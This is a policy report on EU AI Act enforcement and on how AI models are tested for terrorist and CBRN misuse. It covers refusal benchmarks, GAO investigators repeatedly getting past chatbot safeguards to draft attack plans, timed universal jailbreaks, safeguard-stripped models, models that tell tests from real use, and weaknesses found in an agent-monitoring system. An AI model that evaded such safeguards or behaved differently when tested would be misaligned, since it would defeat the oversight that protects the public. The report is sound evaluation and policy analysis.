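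Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

A cyberattack on another company clearly falls within the Code's five-day category, and the Code applies during development as well as after release. The reporting duty had been in force for almost a year. The AI Office has to keep such reports confidential, so it could have received one from OpenAI without members of Parliament knowing. Benifei's complaint therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI missed the deadline, but it does show that people outside the Office can't check whether a provider reported even a very public incident. The Office could fix that by confirming whether it had received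 a report, without releasing the contents.

In August the Commission also opened a complaints channel for the public, another for companies that build on models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The AI Office can use these to receive information that a provider does not report. They might not have helped the OpenAI employees who wanted to call the Canadian police, because a company does not break the AI Act merely by deciding not to call the police.

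### Sharing threat intelligence

A single provider sees only part of what an armed group does. Former Boko Haram members named six AI tools, and each company could read only the conversations on its own service. Several proposals would let companies and governments combine what they know.

The shared intelligence system that Heath recommends would collect reports from AI laboratories, online platforms and governments, check them and send the findings back. It would be modelled on the information sharing and analysis centres that companies in industries such as banking use to warn one another of cyberattacks. Heath suggests housing it within the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body with 44 member companies (GIFCT, 2026), including nearly all the leading AI laboratories or their parent companies.

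GIFCT already runs a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of terrorist images, videos and other files. When one member finds a terrorist video and shares its hash, the others can recognise copies without receiving the video itself. Heath observes that this system tracks content, not the misuse of models. Conversations about explosives have no stable fingerprint because every user words them differently. A system for tracking misuse would therefore have to describe patterns of behaviour.

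Czerwinsky and Macdonald propose connecting AI laboratories with social media companies and letting outside researchers contribute, because researchers often watch small extremist websites whose owners would never join an industry scheme. They see promise in a group that GIFCT set up in early 2026 for its members to develop a shared understanding of threats. An article in War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, calls for permanent structures through which governments and the leading developers can exchange intelligence. Governments may know which groups are training their members to use AI, while the companies can see what those groups ask their models.

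The most obvious objection to providers sharing information about attackers is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and violent fantasies, and most of those who describe violence will never commit any. A shared list of suspects could shut a novelist out of every major service because one provider misread their research. Sharing methods without identities avoids most of this danger and would be enough to warn other providers about a new way of disguising requests. But it would not stop a banned user from opening an account elsewhere. To prevent that, providers would have to exchange something that identifies the person, such as a scrambled version of a phone number. They should do so only in the most serious cases, with a time limit and a way to appeal.

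False alarms are just as hard to avoid. Suppose a provider's reviewers see 1,000 accounts a year that discuss violence against real people, and five of those users would go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the provider might report 20 accounts to the police, including one of the five. Under a looser rule, it might report 400, including four of the five. It would then report three more future attackers, but also 377 more harmless people. Whether that is justified depends partly on how the police respond. A discreet check for earlier threats or a gun licence harms an innocent person far less than a visit from armed officers.

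Some people in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it will report them. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, told Bond that companies should deal with safety before the question of calling the police arises, because chatbots tend to agree even with users who are contemplating harm. A chatbot that challenged such users might prevent some attacks without anyone reading their conversations. But it would do little to stop a determined attacker who only wants technical answers.

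Outside experts could make the remaining decisions more trustworthy. CIPPIC describes reported discussions in Canada about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, so that the company would not decide alone whether to notify the police. Providers could also publish how many accounts they refer each year and, where the police tell them, how many referrals involved a real threat. OpenAI has promised to work on transparency about its referrals, and these figures would show whether the people it refers under its looser criteria are mostly attackers or mostly people who had no plan.

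## How is misuse risk tested, and what have the tests found?

Incident reports reach the AI Office only after something has gone wrong, so the Code requires providers to test their models before release. It lists question sets, simulated attacks and trials with human volunteers as possible methods but lets the provider choose. Outsiders have also run tests, and their results seem to conflict. Campaigners and journalists found that popular chatbots helped would-be attackers about three-quarters of the time, while the largest laboratory trial found no significant difference between novices with and without AI.

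Both results can be right, because the tests measured different things:

| What the test measures | Usual method | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model can do | Exams and simulated tasks | Score, often next to experts' scores |
| Willingness: whether it will do this for an attacker | Harmful requests, with graders reading the replies | Refusal rate or safety score |
| Uplift: how much it helps a real person | A trial in which only some people get the model | Difference in success between the groups |
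| Endurance: how long its safeguards hold | Skilled testers try to defeat them | Hours of work before they succeed |

### Exams and simulated attacks

Capability tests are usually the cheapest. Testers give the model hard questions with known answers and compare its score with those of human experts. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's model o3 did better in early 2025 than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. The format can be demanding, as in several of the biology exams used in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), where each question required the model to pick out all the correct statements from a list of four to ten.

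To test hacking ability, testers often build a practice network and measure how far the model gets through an attack. The British and American government testing institutes did this in 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. But its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write attack code, so it might help a criminal more than a stronger model that refuses.

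A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that it will share it with an attacker or that a novice could use it. A low score isn't fully reassuring either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use, so a model may behave differently once the public has it.

### The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, funded and built a test of whether AI models will help with terrorist and violent extremist misuse. The organisation calls it the first benchmark made specifically for such misuse. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) presents the pilot results, which the organisation published on 1 July.

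The organisation listed about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them on 27 models, using almost 2,500 prompts. Four models were closed, meaning users can reach them only through a company's service, and 23 were open-weight. Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up. Some prompts stated a harmful purpose, some a harmless one and some none. The testers judged whether an answer gave "usable uplift" by comparing it with the results of equivalent web searches.

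The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, the reply opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all replies gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Since 43% of replies were not full refusals, roughly one reply in ten must have complied without being much use.

Refusals were also uneven. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. Compliance with the same technical request ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the purpose the user gave. A model can't check a stated purpose, so this finding supports identity checks and vetted access.

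Two of the 27 models had been altered to stop them from refusing, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Among the models with intact safeguards, Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best, and two models from the French company Mistral did worst. Mistral signed the Code, but a poor result here doesn't necessarily put it in breach, since the systemic-risk duties may not cover help with ordinary bombs.

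Small gaps in the ranking mean little. The pilot produced only about 90 replies per model, so chance alone could move a model's refusal rate by around ten percentage points either way. The overall figures also depend on which models the organisation chose. Most of the 27 were open-weight, so their average does not show what the typical user of a popular chatbot would get.

In October 2026 the organisation shared results from a much larger round, covering more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, some prompts began with the user stating an intent to cause mass harm. A model failed if it gave even "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100.

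That rule is strict, and the share of models that fail it depends partly on how many questions the testers ask. A model that gives a complete dangerous answer to one prompt in 200 has about a 39% chance of giving at least one in 100 prompts (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) and about a 78% chance in 300. The strictness is reasonable for mass-casualty weapons, since an attacker needs only one good answer. But it means that the rise from one-third in July to 60% in October doesn't by itself show that the models got worse.

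Every model whose safeguards had been removed failed the terrorism safety tests in October. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 97 with its safeguards and about three without them. The testing organisation found no evidence that extremist groups were using such models, apart from one extremist chatbot. But groups that run a model on their own computers leave few traces, so finding no evidence of use is less informative here than it would be for ChatGPT.

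### Chatbots and teenage attackers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots with the broadcaster CNN in November and December 2025. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that they used two accounts, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and collected more than 700 responses. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases.

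The gap between this 75% and Tech Against Terrorism's one-third comes partly from what each group counted as help. Engadget mentions that ChatGPT offered campus maps to a user who had asked about school violence. A map is useful to an attacker and easy to find, so it counts as assistance but would hardly count as help beyond a web search. The CCDH study is better evidence of whether a chatbot notices that a child is in trouble than of how much more dangerous the child becomes. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests.

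### Four covert tests by the US government

In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for the US Congress, tried to get complete attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

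All four platforms produced plans with a target, a location, a time and a method. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports that this took under 12 hours on each platform. The prompts triggered safeguards every time, including refusals, removal of information and suspended accounts, but the investigators always got past them. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. GAO judged all four plans feasible.

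The tests are strong evidence that these safeguards could fail against a determined person, but they don't establish how often. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the experiment once per platform. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). GAO did not disclose which platform gave which result, so the published results don't show which company's safeguards are weakest. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

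GAO acknowledges that the information was already public. The platforms assembled it into a workable plan within hours, and GAO thinks a person would have needed weeks or months. Any uplift therefore came from speed and from applying general knowledge to a particular target. That can matter a great deal to someone who would otherwise have given up, and the police have less time to notice a shorter plot.

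But planning is only one part of an attack. If a plot takes four weeks to plan and eight weeks to equip, a model that cuts the planning to one day shortens the whole plot by about a third, to a little over eight weeks. GAO's estimate of weeks or months is also a judgement, since GAO describes no second team that planned the same attacks with only a search engine. An older model might also have collected the same public material nearly as well.

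### How long do safeguards hold?

GAO concluded in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) that no current system was immune to misuse and that safeguards need constant development. If every safeguard can fail, asking how much work it takes to defeat one is more useful than asking whether it can be defeated. Testers measure this work by giving skilled people a fixed goal and recording the hours they spend.

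The British government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 how long its testers took to get past AI models' safeguards against biological misuse. The testers looked for "universal" methods, meaning ones that work across a wide range of harmful requests. They needed about ten minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another model released six months later. They eventually succeeded with every system they tested.

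GAO's 12 hours are not comparable with the institute's seven, because the GAO investigators spent that time producing and refining a whole plan, which included getting past the safeguards, while the institute timed only the work of getting past the safeguards.

Government testers also have advantages that an attacker lacks. CyberScoop reports that when the British institute worked on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave it prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models without safeguards, and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to its classifiers. This help lets testers find weaknesses faster than an outsider could, so an equally skilled attacker would probably need longer than they did. The tests are partly meant to help developers fix weaknesses, and OpenAI says joint testing of its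 biological safeguards has made its products more secure.

The time experts need to get past a model's safeguards is a poor guide to how well those safeguards stop everyone else, because attackers can share what they find. A seven-hour effort would deter someone acting on impulse, but a committed extremist could spend that long in an evening. Once someone publishes a working method, the next person needs only a few minutes. How well safeguards work therefore depends as much on how quickly the provider notices and closes a gap as on how long the gap took to find. Test reports would be more useful if they gave both times.

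### Eight weeks in a laboratory

None of these tests shows whether a model would help a real person succeed more often. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of that question, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included o3, the model that had beaten the virologists. The usual safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help if those safeguards failed.

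Over eight weeks, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. Staff taught them safety and how to use AI, but didn't give them procedures or tell them which materials to choose. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

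Other measures favoured the AI group. Its members did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from AI hindering people to AI more than doubling their success. If a risk tier began at a doubling of success, a provider could not use this trial alone to show that its model fell below that tier.

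The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and skilled forecasters, who had also expected much higher success rates, of 12% and 27%. When only about 5% of people succeed without a model, a trial needs some 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. Few organisations can pay for 860 people to spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

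The volunteers' experience may partly explain why expert-level models helped so little. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials, and novices had no way of recognising these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Between weeks two and eight, volunteers with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

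### Measuring uplift in numbers

The cell-growing task had enough successes to show how researchers calculate uplift:

| Group | Succeeded | Did not succeed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and internet | 53 | 24 | 68.8% |
| Internet only | 42 | 34 | 55.3% |

The success rates differed by 13.6 percentage points, so about 14 more of every 100 novices would succeed with AI. The ratio of the two rates is 68.8 ÷ 55.3, or about 1.25, which means the AI group was about 25% more likely to succeed.

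Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the number who succeeded divided by the number who did not, which gives 53 ÷ 24 ≈ 2.21 with AI and 42 ÷ 34 ≈ 1.24 without. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.79. The same result can therefore appear as "1.25 times" (the ratio of success rates) or "1.79 times" (the odds ratio).

Two groups of this size would differ somewhat by chance even if AI made no difference. The standard error, a measure of that random variation, is about 7.8 points. A 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either side of the observed difference, from about 2 points worse with AI to 29 points better. Most of the range is positive, so AI probably helped, but the trial doesn't quite establish it.

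Hong and colleagues also analyzed separately the people who attended at least 35 sessions. Among these, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). Because this analysis leaves out people who barely took part, random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are comparable. They would differ if, for example, AI kept some weaker students from dropping out.

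*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. On the Boston trial's main measure, the AI group did slightly worse.

### Trials on screen and on paper

Novices do much better with AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. Zhang and colleagues had 57 people with little biology experience work on eight sets of difficult problems, some for up to 13 hours. Those with AI had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), with accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for those without it. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI outscored experts without it. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to experts.

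The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Some people evidently ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use the tools, even if the models do not improve. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

The study was less tightly controlled than the Boston trial. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47 mostly did a single task under one condition. A few participants found exam questions posted online. But these flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. A more important limit is that answering questions correctly on a screen doesn't show that someone could grow a living culture in a lab.

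The widest trial covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model on 527 people, most of whom had taken a course or two in a relevant science. The participants wrote attack plans but carried nothing out. One group used only the internet, another used the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts then scored every plan without knowing which group its writer was in.

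Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that they would find "material uplift" if any score rose by at least 10% of its scale, and by more than chance would explain, both for people writing from scratch and for people revising. Only radiological weapons met this rule. But in all four fields, experts judged the model's instructions as good as an expert teacher's often enough to pass a separate threshold: 69% of cases for chemical weapons, 68% for radiological, 26% for nuclear and 19% for biological. Amazon added safeguards before release, and the model scored below the thresholds in a repeat test.

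The Code sets out this cycle, but the rule for material uplift may be too lenient. A model that greatly improved new plans but not existing ones would pass, even though a real attacker who starts with the model needs help only with new plans. Gupta and colleagues found at least one field in which the effects on new and existing plans went in opposite directions.

Earlier trials were smaller. The research organisation RAND compared 15 teams planning biological attacks and found no significant benefit from using models from summer 2023. Anthropic's internal trials in 2025 found that Claude Opus 4 notably helped participants plan how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to stricter safeguards for that model. Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that such trials had only eight to ten participants. Even the Boston trial used models from mid-2025, several generations behind those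 on sale in December 2026, so its results don't measure how much current models would help.

### Compared with what?

Nearly all these trials compare people who have AI with people who have none. That comparison made sense in 2023, when the alternative to ChatGPT was a search engine. Today, an attacker who can't use the newest model can usually use last year's, or one that anyone can download.

Trials that compare a model with the internet alone also fit EU law badly on the reading that Hacker and colleagues favour, which takes a less advanced model as the baseline. A trial would need a third group with an older model to measure that difference.

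Suppose that 20% of novices complete a practice task with the internet, 32% with a year-old open model and 36% with the newest one. The newest model adds 16 points over the internet but only 4 over the old model. A provider could reasonably describe the first figure as worrying and the second as negligible. The second is closer to what the legal definition requires, but if regulators looked only at that figure, each new model could add 4 points without anyone being held responsible for the total increase. Publishing both figures would avoid this, but the study would need 50% more participants.

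Uplift on a practice task is also only indirect evidence of harm in the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They were guessing, but they were right to expect a smaller effect, because a more skilled novice still has to want to kill people, obtain dangerous material and avoid arrest.

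### When the scores disagree

A provider that reports only its best result could make almost any model look safe. Tech Against Terrorism warns that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating". For example, one model might refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests but answer the other five completely and correctly. Another might refuse only 60, but give 40 answers that contain nothing beyond what is in an encyclopaedia entry. The first model would be far more useful to an attacker, despite its higher refusal rate.

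A model's capability and willingness can also change independently. Removing the safeguards from Llama 3.1 8B cut its safety score to three out of 100 but gave it no new knowledge of chemistry. It is a small model from 2024, and much of its technical advice may be wrong. The low score therefore means that the model will attempt almost any request, but it doesn't measure whether the model can carry the request out. The strongest commercial models have far more knowledge and refuse more often. Removing the safeguards from one of them would be much more dangerous than removing Llama's, even if both models ended up with the same score.

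A highly capable model does not necessarily provide much uplift. The Boston volunteers who could use o3 completed the core tasks no more often than those who couldn't. The same model might help a trained biologist more than a novice, because a biologist can spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question. Most trials leave out trained biologists because novices are far more numerous and few scientists want to kill anyone. But a trial limited to novices doesn't measure how much a model would help the scientists who do.

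Test conditions can also change the result. The Boston trial ran without safety classifiers, whereas participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues faced whatever safeguards the models had. The first approach isolates what the model could contribute, and the second comes closer to what an attacker would get at the time of the test. A provider needs the first result to decide how good its safeguards must be. It therefore matters who can require providers to run such tests and report them in full, which the next section covers.

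### One question or a long conversation

Almost every test of models' willingness to help uses single questions because they are cheap and testers can easily put the same prompts to 130 models and compare the replies. Real plotters come back the next day, describe what went wrong and ask again, and a model that refuses a blunt request may be more likely to comply after an hour of friendly conversation. Tech Against Terrorism calls its pilot a "deliberately conservative floor" for this reason.

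Tests can also overstate the risk, because most benchmarks send each question separately and so don't test a provider's account monitoring. Testing a service the way a customer would use it has the advantage of including that monitoring, and GAO's investigators had accounts suspended when they did this.

Some researchers now score whole conversations. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark in which a simulated user sends a chatbot messages like those of someone drifting towards violence. Graders judge the exchange against a fixed set of criteria. The developers base the scenarios on research into real cases and have a panel of experts check them.

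Results are harder to compare across chatbots when a simulated user writes the messages, because two chatbots that answer the first message differently will receive different second messages. The simulated user may also be more patient or more predictable than a real one. One check is to have people hold some of the conversations and see whether the chatbots rank in the same order. If they don't, the original ranking depends on the simulated user as well as the chatbots.

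## Who sets the testing standards and checks the providers?

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols". By December 2026, no European or American standards body had finished such a protocol for misuse. Providers therefore mostly design their own tests, and the AI Office has to compare results from different methods.

### The missing European standard

The EU usually turns a legal requirement into technical detail through a harmonised standard. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* describes the steps. The European Commission sends a request to a European standards organisation, experts write a draft, and the draft goes through a consultation and a vote. After the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity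 only after this citation. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption means that public authorities have to prove that the company has broken the rules.

Providers of general-purpose models could also benefit from the presumption, because Article 40 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) extends it to the duties in Chapter V. But the Commission has requested standards only for high-risk systems, on ten subjects that include data quality and human oversight. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is holding back standards for general-purpose models because it wants to test the Code first.

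The high-risk standards show how slow this process can be. The Commission first requested them in 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. By October 2025 the work was so late that the two organisations adopted an exceptional package of measures, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. In July 2026 CEN and CENELEC adopted a quality management standard, EN 18286, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. If the Commission requested a standard for misuse testing today and it took as long, it would arrive in about 2030.

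International standards don't fill the gap. The best-known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and others from the same bodies give guidance on risk management and governance. Raza, Radwan and colleagues observe in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) that such frameworks typically prescribe no common set of measurements. A company could follow ISO/IEC 42001 closely without measuring how much its model would help someone carry out a poisoning.

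### American drafts and voluntary guides

The closest thing to a misuse standard is the US draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published the second draft in January 2025. Its practices are voluntary. Comments closed that March, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* shows no final version.

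NIST has since worked on narrower documents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its request for comments on a draft about automated benchmarks (AI 800-2), acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST has also published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmarks.

The draft most relevant to the AI Act is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST published it on 24 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February on how to measure uplift. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term an executive order tells US agencies to use instead of "AI", according to NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026).) European regulators could borrow from the final version, but NIST may not finish it. The NIST centre responsible for the draft has no permanent leader and has stopped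 publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Other guides leave out the parts that matter most for misuse. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, published a best-practice document on evaluations that excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, tests of AI agents, and the interpretation of results. A tester who follows it still has to decide how hard to attack the safeguards and what score is too dangerous. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including CBRN and cyber, but describes itself as a "snapshot of current practices". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials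 in AI Evaluation* adapts methods from medicine, economics and psychology for trials with human volunteers. It lists four kinds of validity to check, such as whether the model caused the difference between the groups, and adds a principle on transparency and repeatability.

In 2025 the AI Office also invited bids for about €9 million of technical work, including evaluation tools for each of the Code's four named risks. The Code doesn't require providers to use these tools, but the Office could use them in its own evaluations. The Commission has also joined the British, Japanese and other governments in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which tried to align how they test AI agents for problems including fraud and cybersecurity threats.

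### Two laboratories and one model

Without a common protocol, two providers can both follow the Code and report results that nobody can compare. In a hypothetical example, providers A and B have built equally capable models. Each runs a trial on the same harmless laboratory task with the safeguards switched off, and each has decided in advance to act if its model at least doubles people's success.

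| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Novices | Biology graduates |
| Comparison group has | Internet only | Internet and last year's model |
| Success in the comparison group | 10% | 50% |
| Success with the new model | 30% | 60% |
| Reported uplift | 3 times | 1.2 times |
| Conclusion | Over the limit | Under the limit |

Laboratory A must add safeguards and B may not have to, although their models are equally capable. Neither broke the rules, because the Code lets each company write its own scenarios and set its own risk tiers. A company can reasonably test novices, because there are more of them, or graduates, because they are more likely to finish. B's limit was unworkable, however, because success can double from 50% only if every volunteer succeeds.

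An official who reads only the two reports might conclude that A's model is much more dangerous. To check this, the official would need results for novices using B's model, or for graduates using A's, with the same comparison group. Even then, the results might differ because the laboratories trained their volunteers differently or because one graded the work more strictly than the other.

Exams have the same problem on a smaller scale. Raza and colleagues describe two ways to mark a multiple-choice question. Testers can take the answer the model gives the highest probability, or read the answer it writes out. The same model can score differently under the two methods. Testers can always see the probabilities in an open-weight model, but some companies hide them in closed models, so testers can't always compare the two kinds on equal terms.

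### What a misuse standard would have to fix

A usable standard would first have to state the attacker's training, budget, time and equipment, because a model that adds nothing for a virologist may add a lot for a student. Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software industry association about the first draft of AI 800-1, listed the difficulty of profiling malicious actors among the main obstacles to managing misuse. A standard could avoid some of that difficulty by defining a few reference attackers and requiring a test result for each. They could include a novice working alone for two months, a trained biologist with access to a laboratory, and a group with a full-time AI unit like those the former Boko Haram members described.

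The standard would also have to specify how hard testers must try to draw out what the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. This covers the hours they spend, the tools they give the model, and any further training. The Code requires testers to match the attackers in the scenario but doesn't state how many hours or how much money that would take. A minimum would help, as would requiring testers to report how the score changed as they put in more effort, because a score that was still rising when they stopped means they stopped too early.

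The baseline is easier to specify. Each trial could compare the new model with the internet alone and with one older model named in the standard. A standards committee would need to replace the named model every year or so, but it could do this in a short annex without reopening the rest of the document.

A pass mark needs a rule about uncertainty as well as a number. If the limit were a doubling of success, the Boston laboratory trial's best estimate would be below it, but its 95% range would extend above it. The models in that trial would pass if only the best estimate counted, and fail if the whole range had to lie below the limit. The looser rule gives companies a reason to run small trials, which are less likely to show a significant problem, while the stricter rule encourages larger ones.

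The pass mark must also prevent good results from hiding a bad one. Raza and colleagues propose that an AI agent that acts unsafely in at least 20% of tests should get the lowest safety band, whatever its other scores. A similar rule would suit misuse testing, but a 20% threshold is far too high for mass-casualty weapons, where one complete answer may be enough.

Testing produces questions, correct answers and successful attacks on safeguards, and a full set of these would be valuable to a terrorist. If the set were published, developers could also train on the questions, on purpose or by accident, which would make later scores meaningless. But if each company keeps its own set secret, outsiders can't tell whether the questions were any good. The AI Office or an approved laboratory could hold a common set, let graders see it only on secured machines, and publish harmless samples with a description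 of the method.

Finally, a test result describes a model as it was when tested, but a provider may adjust the model's safeguards every week, and nobody can repeat an eight-week laboratory trial after each adjustment. The standard could require a quick automated test after every change, and a new trial with people only when the automated test score changes by more than a set amount or the model gains an important new tool.

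### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent external evaluators, in addition to the provider's own staff, to test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must know the field, have experience testing models, and protect confidential information. The provider must give them enough access, time and resources to do the work properly.

There are two exceptions. The first lets a provider skip outside evaluation of a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" in that respect than a model that has already been through the process. This keeps scarce experts from spending time on minor updates, but the provider makes the comparison itself. If it underestimates the new model's risk, the outside evaluators who might have noticed the mistake won't examine the model.

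The other exception applies when a provider looks for qualified evaluators early enough but can't appoint any. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 working days. The provider can still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test for biological or chemical misuse, and they are often busy, so this exception may apply fairly often. An evaluator also usually depends on the provider for access, and sometimes for payment, so it could lose the next contract if it writes a harsh report.

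The scientific panel of 60 experts is a check that providers don't control. Risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level, and it can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. It can't impose fines or inspect models itself, so an alert about misuse would have to rest on published tests, incidents, or information the Commission obtained at the panel's request.

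### Assessors inside the company

Most outside evaluators use a model over the internet, much as customers do. They can test what it will answer, but they can't easily see whether the company's staff act on warnings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026), a paper led by GovAI researchers, proposes that independent evaluators work in the developer's offices with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

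Two pilots had taken place when they wrote. In March 2026 one employee of METR, the evaluation group, spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that METR thought an outsider would have been very unlikely to spot. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

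Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to become continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details from a report but could not remove findings just because it disliked them. Serious problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and to a government body if nobody resolved them. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such assessors.

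The proposal concentrates on how companies use AI internally, so it would do little at first about terrorists or fraudsters. But assessors could use the same access to answer questions about misuse that outsiders can't answer today. For example, they could check how quickly somebody reviewed 100 accounts that the monitoring system had flagged for planning violence, and what the company did next. Charnock and colleagues also suggest extending the assessments to the security of model weights.

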